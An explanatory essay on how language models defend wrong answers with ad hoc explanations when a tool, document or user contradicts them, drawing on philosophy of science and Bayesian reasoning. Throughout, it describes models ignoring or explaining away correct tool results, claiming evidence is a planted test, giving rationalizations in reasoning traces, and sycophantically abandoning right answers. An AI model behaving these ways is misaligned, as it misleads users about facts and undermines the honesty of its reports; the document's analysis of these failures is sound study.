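# How language models defend wrong answers with ad hoc explanations when shown counterevidence

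## What a model does when evidence contradicts its answer

When a language model gives a wrong answer, contrary information often appears later in the same conversation. A calculator may return a different number, a document may give a different date, or the user may object. The model can then give up its answer, or keep it and offer a reason to discount the new information. Some of these reasons are good, but others are inventions that do nothing except protect the answer. Philosophers of science have argued about the difference for more than a century, because scientists face much the same choice when a prediction fails.

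Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant for the total of an invoice. The assistant answers 4,318 euros. It then runs a spreadsheet tool over the file, and the tool returns 4,381. At least five replies are open to it:

- "I made a mistake. The total is 4,381 euros."
- "The tool must have read an old file. The total is 4,318 euros."
- "I meant the total before the discount, which is 4,318 euros."
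- "This mismatch must be a test of whether I will change my answer. The total is 4,318 euros."
- "The total is 4,318 euros," with no word about the tool.

The tool's figure is counterevidence, meaning information that would be unlikely or impossible if the assistant's answer and its background assumptions were all true. Blaming an old file, bringing up a discount and suspecting a test are all ways of keeping the answer 4,318 by changing a background assumption instead. This report calls such a move a rescue.

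The wording of an ad hoc explanation doesn't show whether it is any good. Offices do keep old copies of files, and people do plant errors to test an assistant. The two figures differ by 63, a multiple of nine, which suggests that someone swapped two neighbouring digits, but it could have been either the assistant or whoever typed the spreadsheet. Only the discount explanation looks implausible on its face, because a discount makes a total smaller and 4,318 is already the smaller number.

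### Where the error lies

Call the assistant's answer *h*, for hypothesis. On its own, *h* predicts nothing about what a spreadsheet tool will return. To get that far the assistant also needs auxiliary assumptions, the background assumptions that connect an answer to something testable: the tool opened the right file, the file is current and lists every item, the formula adds all the rows, and both figures stand for the same total. Call the whole bundle *a*. The reasoning then runs:

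1. If *h* and *a* are both true, the tool returns 4,318.
2. The tool does not return 4,318.
3. So *h* and *a* are not both true.

Logic alone can't settle whether the answer, the file, or both are wrong. The third line fits a wrong answer and a working tool, and it fits a right answer and a stale file equally well. It also fits both being wrong, for example if the true total is 4,390 and nobody has updated the file.

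At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed physics experiment shows that something in a group of propositions is wrong, but not which one, because a physicist cannot read an instrument without trusting the theory behind it. One of his examples is an experiment by Wiener that seemed to refute Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one can keep Neumann's claim by giving up a different assumption, about which kind of energy measures the brightness of light.

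Some claims can't be protected from counterevidence in this way. The philosopher Donald Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, which is false if enough observed positions of a planet lie off the ellipse. Newton's laws, by contrast, yield no orbit until an astronomer adds assumptions about which bodies and forces are present. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the spot. Leverrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun, to explain why Mercury's orbit was off by less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted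 for the discrepancy by replacing Newton's theory. Leverrier defended Newton's laws in the same way both times, so astronomers could tell which defense was right only by looking for the planet.

The American logician W. V. O. Quine extended the problem from physics to all beliefs. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he held that a person can keep any statement "come what may" by making large enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by "pleading hallucination". The assistant that says it is being tested makes a similar plea, since it rejects the observation itself. Quine was not recommending that people protect their beliefs this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he thought that in practice people prefer to change as little as possible, and to change their least central beliefs.

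Philosophers usually call the combined difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem, and it is easy to overstate. Gillies objects that any real test involves only a limited group of assumptions. The calculation of Uranus's orbit, for example, did not depend on whether bees make honey from nectar. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, adds that Duhem's argument does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. This seems right. In the invoice example, the file might be old, but that saves the model's answer only if an older version exists and adds up to 4,381.

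Duhem gave no rule for deciding which rescues are reasonable. He appealed to "good sense", which the philosopher Milena Ivanova interprets as the scientist's intuition. His example was Biot, who defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another until Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Duhem thought Biot could have kept defending the theory without violating logic, but that doing so would have gone against good sense. This offers little guidance, and Gillies treats it more as the start of an analysis than as an answer.

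But the assistant is usually better placed than the physicist to check assumptions one at a time. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the trouble from the state of the whole body, and contrasted him with a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and look at each one. With an invoice, the assistant can check many of the parts separately. It can look up the date of the file, add the rows again or search for a discount line. Each of these is an independent test, which is a check of the added assumption that does not rely on the evidence it was invented to explain away. A rescue is ad hoc if its added assumption has no support apart from the need to save the answer, though philosophers have proposed stricter definitions. The suspicion that the evidence is part of a test is harder to check independently, because whatever the assistant looks at next could be part of the test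 too.

### What the model has to go on

A language model draws on both its training and its context. During training, developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, and these parameters come to store many facts. The context is everything in the current conversation, including any documents, and it can conflict with the stored facts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a model reads a text that gets a fact wrong, such as one that says London is the capital of France, and then answers a question about that fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) explains that a model should follow the document if the task is about the document and resist it if the task calls for the model's own knowledge. A model that keeps its answer despite a contrary text is therefore not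 necessarily making a mistake.

The assistant got 4,318 by reading the invoice and adding, since no model will have learned a private invoice's total in training. The challenge came from a tool, an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator, search engine or code runner. The tool's output enters the context as more text, and nothing makes the model treat it as more reliable than its own sums. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports that when a tool contradicts something a model learned in training, the model may favor either one, depending on the conditions.

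*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models solving mathematics problems. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and alternated between reasoning and running code. In an audit of more than 32,000 cases, between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong answers involved a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the tool's result. In over half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. The tool returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, as it had in its own reasoning. Across four models and four sets of problems, cases where the model overrode a correct tool result always made up at least 15 percent of all errors.

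These are shares of *wrong* answers, so they do not show how often a model was right to distrust its tool. Distrust is sometimes right, because the model writes the code that the tool runs, and faulty code can return wrong results. For this reason, Xu and colleagues also warn against accepting every result. Trusting a result requires another auxiliary assumption, that the code does what it was meant to do.

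Many models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is often the only place where an observer can see a model use or dismiss the figure 4,381. However, the trace may not show why the model keeps its answer. The model may be rationalizing, which means giving a reason that is not the actual cause.

A feedback turn is a message that responds to the model's answer. The user might ask "Are you sure?" or paste in the supplier's own copy of the invoice. If the model then revises its answer, this is called self-correction, a term that also covers revisions the model makes without prompting.

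### What "belief" means here

For convenience, we can say that the assistant believes the total is 4,318. "Belief" here means a stable pattern in what a model says and does. The assistant gives the same figure when the user rephrases the question, and enters it when the user asks it to book the payment.

There is some evidence that capable models' answers to related questions follow a consistent pattern. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80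 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The pattern can also shift while a model reasons. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, roughly half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they wrote.

Philosophers dispute whether any of this is belief in the full sense. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, perhaps with some further conditions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concedes that some versions of this view might imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Representationalists require the right kind of internal state. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four criteria for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept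 all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The invoice example works just as well if the sceptic reads "belief" as shorthand.

### Ignoring, explaining away and capitulating

Duhem repeats a laboratory rule from the physiologist Claude Bernard. Suppose a researcher cuts a nerve root, expecting part of the body to stop moving, and then sees it twitch. He must report the twitch, and he may not attribute it to a secondary cause unless a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. A language model can break either part of this rule, by leaving out counterevidence or by explaining it away without support. The two failures are easy to confuse because the model keeps its wrong answer, 4,318, in both cases.

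Ignoring evidence is a failure of uptake, which means using the evidence in some way in later reasoning or answers. The assistant that simply repeats 4,318 may never have used the tool's figure of 4,381. An assistant that explains the figure away has used it, for example by attributing it to an old file or a planted test. Sometimes the model also makes up support for its explanation, as *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports of open-weight models working on visual puzzles. Showing the figure again more prominently might help a model that overlooked it, but it will do little for a model that explains it away. In that case, the useful step is to check the explanation.

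It can be impossible to tell from a final answer whether a model ignored a tool's result or explained it away, because the model may argue against the result in its reasoning trace and then not mention it to the user. The "Tool Ignored" label that Xu and colleagues gave their 15 percent covers any case in which the model overrode a correct result, whether or not it had an explanation for doing so.

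Capitulation is the opposite error, in which the model gives up a right answer because of pressure or bad evidence. Suppose 4,318 was correct and the file really was old. The user writes that the figure looks wrong, and the assistant apologises and switches to 4,381. This reply could be identical to the honest correction at the top of the list, differing only in the facts about the invoice and the evidence the assistant had.

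Language models commonly abandon right answers when users challenge them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, and a user's false claim changed 15 to 34 percent. Some of those changes will have replaced wrong answers, so not all of them are capitulations. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by sorting questions according to whether the model's first answer was right. After a right answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the model received a reference note with relevant evidence. Four small open models abandoned right answers at average rates from 17 to 74 percent, and corrected between 54 and 64 percent of wrong ones when given the note.

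The claim that a user's bare disagreement carries "no information" is debatable. A bookkeeper who says "no, 4,381" while holding the paper invoice is giving testimony, and the assistant should give it some weight. This is one reason to vary evidence and pressure separately. *BeliefScope* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of user influence for not doing so.

Another reason is that training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to good evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, this way, its rate of yielding on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which good evidence corrected its wrong answers also fell, by about 50 points.

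## When philosophers call an added assumption ad hoc

*Ad hoc* is Latin for "for this". Votsis notes in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* that the Oxford English Dictionary defines it as "formed, arranged, or done for a particular purpose only". By that definition, every assumption added to save a theory from counterevidence is ad hoc. Adams and Leverrier posited a new planet specifically to account for Uranus's orbit, and nobody faults them for it. Worrall (2003) remarks in *Adhocness and Content-Increase* that a general ban on such assumptions would condemn many of the most celebrated successes in science.

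Philosophers who use "ad hoc" as a criticism need a narrower meaning that explains why some assumptions added to save a theory deserve less belief than others. Schindler points out in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that "introduced only to save the theory" doesn't explain this, because it describes a motive without saying what is wrong with the assumption.

### Whether anyone can test it

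Karl Popper made the best-known proposal in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and the more observations it rules out, the more falsifiable it is. Popper says an added assumption must not make the whole system less falsifiable, and should make it more so. His example of a good addition is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from being in the same state.

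The invoice from the previous section shows what the rule is for. At first, the assistant's answer and its background assumptions rule out every tool result except 4,318. If the assistant adds "the tool is unreliable", no number the tool returns could contradict its answer. If it instead adds "the tool read a copy saved before the supplier's last correction", it could be shown wrong in a new way, because the date on the file might be later than the correction.

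Popper listed four ways that an imaginary opponent, who regards the laws of nature as human conventions, could avoid a refutation. The opponent could add an ad hoc assumption, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt that the theorist has been clever enough. An assistant can do all of these. It changes a definition when it says "I meant the total before the discount", and it doubts whoever supplied the evidence when it says "this mismatch must be a test". It might use the fourth by saying "there is surely a way to reconcile the two figures".

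Popper held that anyone who changes a definition has made a new theory and must examine it from scratch. He thought scientists should reject a repeatable experiment only on the basis of a counter-experiment. They could disregard a bare promise that someone would find a missing derivation later. But he thought it "quite harmless" to attribute a measurement to error if it can't be repeated. An assistant can seldom use this excuse, since it can easily run a spreadsheet tool again.

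A testable assumption can still be a poor one. In an example Schindler takes from earlier critics of Popper, someone who believes that bread nourishes hears that bread from one region of France has made people ill, and decides that all bread nourishes except bread from that region. The new belief looks like a patch, but anyone can test it about as easily as the old one, by trying more bread from the region and from elsewhere.

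### A rescue that was testable and still looked contrived

Popper's own example of a bad rescue caused him more trouble. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and that the earth moves through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two arms at right angles to each other and looked for a difference in the return times. If both arms have length *L*, the apparatus moves through the ether at speed *v*, and light travels at speed *c*, the round trips should take:

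- along the direction of motion: (2*L*/*c*) ÷ (1 − *v*²/*c*²)
- across it: (2*L*/*c*) ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

The first travel time is slightly longer, so turning the apparatus should have shifted the beams' interference pattern. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that bodies shrink in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At the earth's orbital speed, they would shrink by about five parts in a billion. Multiplying the first travel time by this factor makes it equal the second, so the expected shift disappears.

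Popper wrote in 1934 that this contraction had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with the experiment. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that he was wrong. The contraction makes the two times equal only if the arms are equal. With arms of lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂, a difference remains:

2(*L*₁ − *L*₂) ÷ (*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²))

This difference depends on *v*, the earth's speed through the ether, which should vary with the time of day and the season. The contraction therefore predicts a small drift in the pattern over the months. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for the drift with an apparatus whose arms were unequal, and reported in 1932 that they had found none. Their experiment tested the supposedly untestable assumption, and refuted its simple form, two years before Popper's book came out.

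Popper later admitted the mistake in a footnote. He kept the example as an illustration of *degrees* of ad hocness, because he considered the contraction less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity. But lower testability doesn't explain why physicists had disliked it. Michelson, whose null result it explained away, found it "rather artificial". Einstein complained about "ad hoc contrived hypotheses", and Lorentz himself conceded in 1904 that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial". None of these complaints is about testability, and according to the historian Gerald Holton, whom Schindler cites, nobody at the time proposed to decide the matter by testing the contraction's further predictions.

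Grünbaum returned to the subject in 1976 with a more technical criticism. Popper had said that a good change increases a theory's content, which is roughly how much information it gives about the world, and he had offered six definitions of content. Worrall goes through Grünbaum's case against five of them, which rests largely on one simple point. Before 1846, astronomers' calculations assumed that there were seven planets, which implied that a telescope pointed at Neptune's position would show no planet there. Popper's definitions required Adams and Leverrier to add a claim to the theory, but they replaced this one, so each version of the theory has consequences that the other lacks.

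The sixth definition sets content equal to 1 minus the theory's probability. Popper also held that every universal theory has probability zero, so all such theories have the same content, 1, and no change to one can increase it.

The same thing happens when an assistant defends its answer against counterevidence by replacing "the file is current" with "the file is old". The assistant asserts about as much as before. The number of claims in an excuse is a poor guide to its quality, though a more elaborate excuse may sound better because it contains more of them.

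### Whether its predictions come true

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, thought it was a mistake to judge theories one at a time. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) describes scientists as working within a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of claims that they refuse to give up, such as Newton's three laws and the law of gravitation, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a programme also includes hints about which changes to try. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian looks for another body that might be pulling on it.

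This makes rescuing a theory a normal part of science. Lakatos judges the series of theories that results. He calls a series theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series that fails on either count is degenerating. Trivial predictions don't count, such as predicting that the next swan will be white after seeing one white swan.

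Lakatos accordingly distinguished three senses of "ad hoc", which Schindler summarizes:

- *ad hoc*₁: the added assumption makes no new predictions.
- *ad hoc*₂: it makes new predictions, but none has been confirmed.
- *ad hoc*₃: it doesn't grow out of the programme's own plan for solving problems.

"Tools sometimes make mistakes" is ad hoc in the first sense. "The tool read an old file" is ad hoc in the second until someone finds that the file is old. The third sense is hard to apply to an invoice because a single sum has no research plan behind it.

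Worrall gives a nearly pure case of the first kind. Immanuel Velikovsky, a popular writer of the 1950s, claimed that a comet had passed close to the earth in biblical times, parting the Red Sea and bringing down the walls of Jericho. Other cultures that kept good records should have recorded similar events, but several had not. Velikovsky answered that the trauma had caused collective amnesia, which he attributed to exactly the cultures whose records didn't fit his theory.

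Velikovsky's revised theory correctly implies that those cultures left no record of a catastrophe, which the original did not. This doesn't support the theory, because he had used the missing records to decide which of them had amnesia. The philosopher Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, made this idea part of his definition of a new fact. Under his definition, even a well-known fact can count as new if nobody designed the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before 1915, but it counted in favour of general relativity because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce it.

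Worrall defends a refined version of this kind of rule. If a scientist uses some data to fix the details of an auxiliary assumption, those data can't also support the theory as a whole, but they may still strongly support the assumption for anyone who already accepts the theory. Similarly, if we knew that the invoice came to 4,318 euros, the figure 4,381 would be good evidence that something was wrong with the file. But the total is in dispute, so the assistant can't count its explanation's fit with 4,381 as evidence for 4,318.

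Leverrier defended Newton's laws in the same way when he proposed Neptune and Vulcan, but only Neptune was found. Each proposal predicted something that astronomers could check with a telescope. Both were acceptable under Popper's rule when Leverrier made them, and both were theoretically progressive under Lakatos's definition. Lakatos acknowledged that one can tell immediately whether a new theory makes extra predictions, but that confirming them may take indefinitely long.

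An assistant rarely has to wait that long, since it can open the file and check the date. Lakatos's tolerance is a more serious obstacle to applying his ideas to language models. He held that no theory is refuted until a better one appears, and he thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's laws during the decades when nobody could explain Mercury's orbit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, even Popper accepted that scientists can keep a theory after failed predictions when they have no better alternative.

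This patience suits Newton's laws, which by then had well over a century of successes behind them, but not a sum that an assistant worked out a minute ago. As *Hypothesis that saves the day* notes, scientists decide for themselves which claim in a bundle is under test and which are background knowledge. An assistant that treats its first answer as a hard core has chosen badly. The counterevidence also usually supplies a rival answer, in this case 4,381.

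### Whether there was any reason to expect it

Many philosophers, including Lakatos, Zahar and Worrall, have linked ad hocness to a lack of independent support. Independent support is support from anything other than the evidence the assumption explains away.

Schindler thinks this is wrong in both directions. One of his examples is the "Gosse dodge", named after a Victorian naturalist. A creationist who is shown fossils replies that God wrote them into the rock, perhaps to test our faith. Taken as a claim about all fossils, the reply also covers fossils nobody has dug up yet, so every new one would seem to support it, but it is still a dodge. Schindler grants that a defender of the criterion he rejects could insist on evidence of a different *kind*, which seems a fair answer. But the example closely resembles the assistant's "this must be a test", which can explain away any new document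 just as the dodge explains away any new fossil.

Nobody had independent evidence of Neptune before astronomers saw it through a telescope, but the philosopher Jarrett Leplin found no sign that astronomers of the time thought it was ad hoc to propose that the planet existed.

Leplin had proposed a very demanding definition in 1975. Schindler counts twelve conditions in it, which fall under five headings. The assumption must remove an anomaly, and it must have no other support from evidence or theory. Its truth must still be an open question, and it must be consistent with the theory and with accepted knowledge. The theory must also face other problems that seem connected with the anomaly, so that removing this anomaly alone leaves a deeper problem unsolved. Lorentz's contraction hypothesis fits this definition well, because he needed further assumptions for further experiments and Einstein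 later dealt with these problems together. But Schindler objects that, under the last condition, a theory with only one anomaly can't have an ad hoc defense. No excuse that an assistant invented for a single mismatch would then count as ad hoc.

Schindler bases his own definition on one part of this, the lack of theoretical support. He calls an assumption introduced to save a theory ad hoc if the troublesome data are evidence for it, but neither the theory nor accepted background theories give any good reason to believe it rather than its denial. The reason may be a derivation, a causal explanation, or a demonstration that the alternatives are impossible. The theory that supplies the reason must itself have evidence behind it, since otherwise anyone could invent a theory to justify the assumption.

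His clearest case is about Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28 and 47 degrees from the sun, respectively. Ptolemy's astronomy puts the earth at the centre and has each planet circle a point that itself circles the earth. To keep Mercury and Venus near the sun, Ptolemaic astronomers stipulated that these points stay on the line between the earth and the sun, though nothing else in the theory required it. In Copernicus's theory, the two planets orbit inside the earth's orbit, so from earth they always appear near the sun. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* proposes a related standard, that a solution is ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it fails to diagnose the problem. By that standard, "The tool must have gone wrong" is ad hoc, but "The tool skipped line 7 because the amount is stored as text" is not, provided line 7 really is stored that way.

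Lorentz seems to have understood ad hocness much as Schindler does. He suggested that the forces holding a solid body together travel through the ether, as electric forces do, and that motion would therefore alter them in the same way. In 1915 he told Einstein that the contraction would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this more. Zahar accepted this defense, but Schindler does not, because Lorentz had admitted there was "no reason" to assume the two kinds of force behave alike, and because the argument needed a balance of forces that electrostatics does not allow.

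This account is troubling, at least when applied to language models. Schindler says that the assumption that Neptune existed was never ad hoc because Newton's theory gave good reason to expect another planet, given the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. An assistant could argue in the same way that the total is 4,318 and that, given the tool's different result, the tool must be wrong. The requirement that the theory have its own evidence blocks this argument. Newton's theory had plenty, while the assistant's sum may have none beyond a single pass through the figures.

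The other worry is that judging assumptions by their fit with accepted knowledge favours whatever people already believe. If the earth moves around the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift over the year, but nobody in Copernicus's day could see this shift. He had to suppose that the stars were much farther away than people thought. This assumption was ad hoc by Schindler's own reckoning, but it was true, and astronomers first measured the shift in 1838. Schindler accepts that an ad hoc assumption can be worth making when nothing better is available. But a language model's background knowledge from training stops at some date, so a model that judges documents by their fit with that knowledge may dismiss accurate news as fake.

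### The neutrino, and the four cases together

In beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, a nucleus emits an electron. Physicists expected all the electrons from a given kind of decay to carry the same energy, but they measured every value up to a maximum. Energy seemed to be disappearing. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is conserved only on average. In a letter to colleagues in December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed that a second particle carries off the missing energy. This particle would have no electric charge and very little mass, which would explain why nobody had seen it.

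Pauli's particle looks more ad hoc than the contraction. He called the idea a desperate remedy, and in 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that such a particle would almost always pass through the whole earth without leaving a trace. But physicists had a strong theoretical reason to expect something like it, because energy conservation had held up everywhere else. Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, which includes the particle, also accounted for the shape of the energy curve long before Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in 1956.

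| Added assumption | New prediction at the time? | Theoretical reason to expect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Yes, a planet at a stated position | Yes, from Newton's laws | Found in 1846 |
| Vulcan | Yes, a planet inside Mercury's orbit | Yes, from the same laws | Never found |
| Neutrino | Yes, but beyond the instruments of the day | Yes, from energy conservation | Detected in 1956 |
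| Contraction | Yes, though nobody pressed it | Weak | Simple form failed in 1932 |

Neither of the middle columns reliably predicts the last one. The case for Vulcan was strong, but the planet doesn't exist. Physicists in 1930 could easily have dismissed the neutrino as an excuse because no instrument of the day could detect it, yet it was later detected. A judge who calls a rescue ad hoc is therefore assessing how much reason there is to believe it now, not whether it is true.

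### The assumption, its history or the person

Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with an ad hoc assumption. Schindler thinks the problem is in the assumption itself and how it relates to everything else we know, regardless of how anyone feels about it. If he is right, someone can judge a single reply from a model without seeing the rest of the conversation, but needs to know the facts of the case. For example, "The tool must have read an old file" is reasonable if an office keeps four versions of every invoice, but arbitrary if it keeps a single locked copy.

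Lakatos, Zahar and Worrall judge an assumption by its history, including which data shaped it and what came before it. If the assistant had warned, before running the tool, that the file looked out of date, then blaming the old file afterwards would not be an invention to save the answer. If it had instead already blamed the tool's rounding and then the currency, and been wrong each time, the old file would be its third excuse. A judge who sees only the last reply can't tell these two situations apart, and so on this view needs the whole transcript.

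Popper held that we have to look at the methods a theory's defenders use to tell whether they are protecting it from refutation, because its logical form doesn't show this. Whenever they rescued the theory, he wanted them to test it again. If an assistant explained away counterevidence by blaming a file, this standard would require it to then open the file and check.

A third group faults the person who adds the assumption. Scott holds that someone who adopts a hypothesis ad hoc lacks a good reason for adopting it. *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) separates a formal kind of ad hocness, in which the added assumption was improbable to begin with, from an argumentative kind, in which the person reasons badly by ignoring that improbability. Holton and, more recently, J. C. Hunt go further and treat the charge as largely a matter of scientific taste. Schindler replies that scientists could then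 patch any theory as they pleased and would have no grounds for objecting to one another's patches.

Applying this third view to a model requires knowing why the model kept its answer, which its reasoning trace may not show. Good work could also count as ad hoc under this view. Leverrier wanted to save Newton's laws both times, and Neptune still turned out to exist. For a single reply, it makes more sense to examine the assumption first, then the history if there is a transcript, and to treat motive as a separate question.

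### Criteria that most accounts share

No definition has won general agreement, and Grünbaum himself suspected that there may be no precise logical one. Still, most accounts would count the following in favour of a rescue, though they give the items very different weight:

- **Independent support.** There is some reason to believe the added assumption besides the need to save the answer, such as an old date on the file.
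- **Independent test.** Someone could check the assumption without relying on the evidence it explains away, and the check could go against it.
- **New predictions.** The assumption leads to something that nobody used in constructing it, and this turns out to be correct.
- **Fit with what is known.** Well-supported background knowledge makes the assumption more credible than its denial.
- **No growing pile of exceptions.** The answer doesn't need a fresh excuse for each new piece of counterevidence.

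The accounts disagree about whether a rescue must succeed. Popper requires only that it make predictions that could fail, while Lakatos and Worrall also require some of those predictions to come true. The accounts also disagree about what counts as support. Schindler insists on theoretical reasons. He holds that physicists still have grounds to call the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, ad hoc after the discovery of the Higgs particle, because the theory still contains numbers that they must put in by hand. Friederich and colleagues, whom he criticizes, think the discovery settled the question. The disagreement matters little in practice for an invoice. If the file turns out to be out of date and the current version adds up to 4,318, the office can pay the bill whether or not anyone had a theoretical reason to expect it.

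The last criterion is the hardest to apply because there is no agreed way to count assumptions. Schindler raises this problem against philosophers who equate ad hocness with a lack of unity, arguing that every theory relies on many auxiliary assumptions and that their number depends on how one divides them. It is easier to count how many times a model has changed its explanation after the previous one failed.

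## How probability divides blame between the answer and the evidence

Bayesians try to calculate how far an assistant should lower its confidence in 4,318 euros when the spreadsheet tool returns 4,381, which philosophers' criteria for a good rescue leave open. They treat the strength of a belief as a probability between 0 and 1, and revise it with Bayes's theorem. The theorem multiplies the probability of each possibility before the evidence, called the prior, by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the probabilities after the evidence, called posteriors.

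### Newton's laws and the speeding moon

Later Bayesians built on an example about the moon, which appears to speed up slightly over the centuries. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the effect from Newton's laws, and astronomers took this as a triumph for Newton. In 1853 the astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in the derivation, and the corrected figure no longer matched the observations. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, notes that astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. Instead of rejecting Newton's laws, they gave up the background assumption that tidal friction and similar influences barely affect the earth's rotation. If the earth's rotation slows, the moon seems to speed up, because astronomers measured time by the length of the day.

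To find out whether this was reasonable, Dorling guessed the beliefs of a typical astronomer. He gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption of negligible friction a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. Together, the theory and the assumption rule out what astronomers saw. He also supposed that the observation was 50 times as likely if friction matters as if friction is negligible and a rival theory is true.

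| Possibility | Prior | Relative chance of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, friction negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, friction matters | 0.36 | 50 | 18 |
| Newton wrong, friction negligible | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Newton wrong, friction matters | 0.04 | 50 | 2 |

The products add up to 20.06. The probability of Newton's theory is therefore 18 ÷ 20.06, or 0.897, almost the same as at the start. The probability that friction is negligible falls from 0.6 to 0.06 ÷ 20.06, or 0.003.

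The theory survived more because of the factor of 50 than because of its higher prior. When Dorling swapped the two priors, the theory still fell only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the assumption fell from 0.9 to 0.067. Hardly any rival to Newton's theory could explain the moon's motion either, so giving it up would not have helped. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. Most rival theories predicted a rise, so the failed prediction made Marx's theory significantly less probable.

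Colin Howson and Peter Urbach made the approach popular in a 1989 textbook. Their example was the nineteenth-century hypothesis that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, which chlorine's measured weight seemed to contradict. With the same priors as Dorling's, the probability of the hypothesis falls only to 0.878, while the probability that the measurements are reliable falls to 0.073. A person can divide the blame rationally and still blame the wrong thing, as in this case, where the measurements were roughly right. Chemists learned only in the twentieth century that chlorine is a mixture of atoms of two different weights.

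### A formula for the invoice

Michael Strevens argued in 2001 that this treatment begs the question against anyone who thinks there is no rational way to divide the blame. He proposed considering only the logical consequence of a failed prediction, which is that the answer *h* and the auxiliary assumptions *a* are not both true.

Before the evidence, the probability that both are true is P(*h*)P(*a*|*h*), where P(*a*|*h*) is the probability that the assumptions hold if the answer is right. Ruling out this combination leaves a total probability of 1 − P(*h*)P(*a*|*h*). The answer is still right in only one part of what remains, where *h* is true and *a* is false, and this part has probability P(*h*)(1 − P(*a*|*h*)). Dividing the part by the total gives the posterior:

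P(*h* | not both *h* and *a*) = P(*h*)(1 − P(*a*|*h*)) ÷ (1 − P(*h*)P(*a*|*h*))

Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in its sum, and the tool works with probability 0.95 whether or not the sum is right. After the tool contradicts the sum, the probability that the sum is right falls to 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.31. The assistant should now think its sum is probably wrong, so "the tool must have failed" is a poor excuse.

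Now suppose the assistant had good reason to start with 0.99 confidence in its answer, perhaps because it had added the rows in several different ways. The same contradiction from the same tool lowers that confidence only to 0.83, so the excuse is now reasonable.

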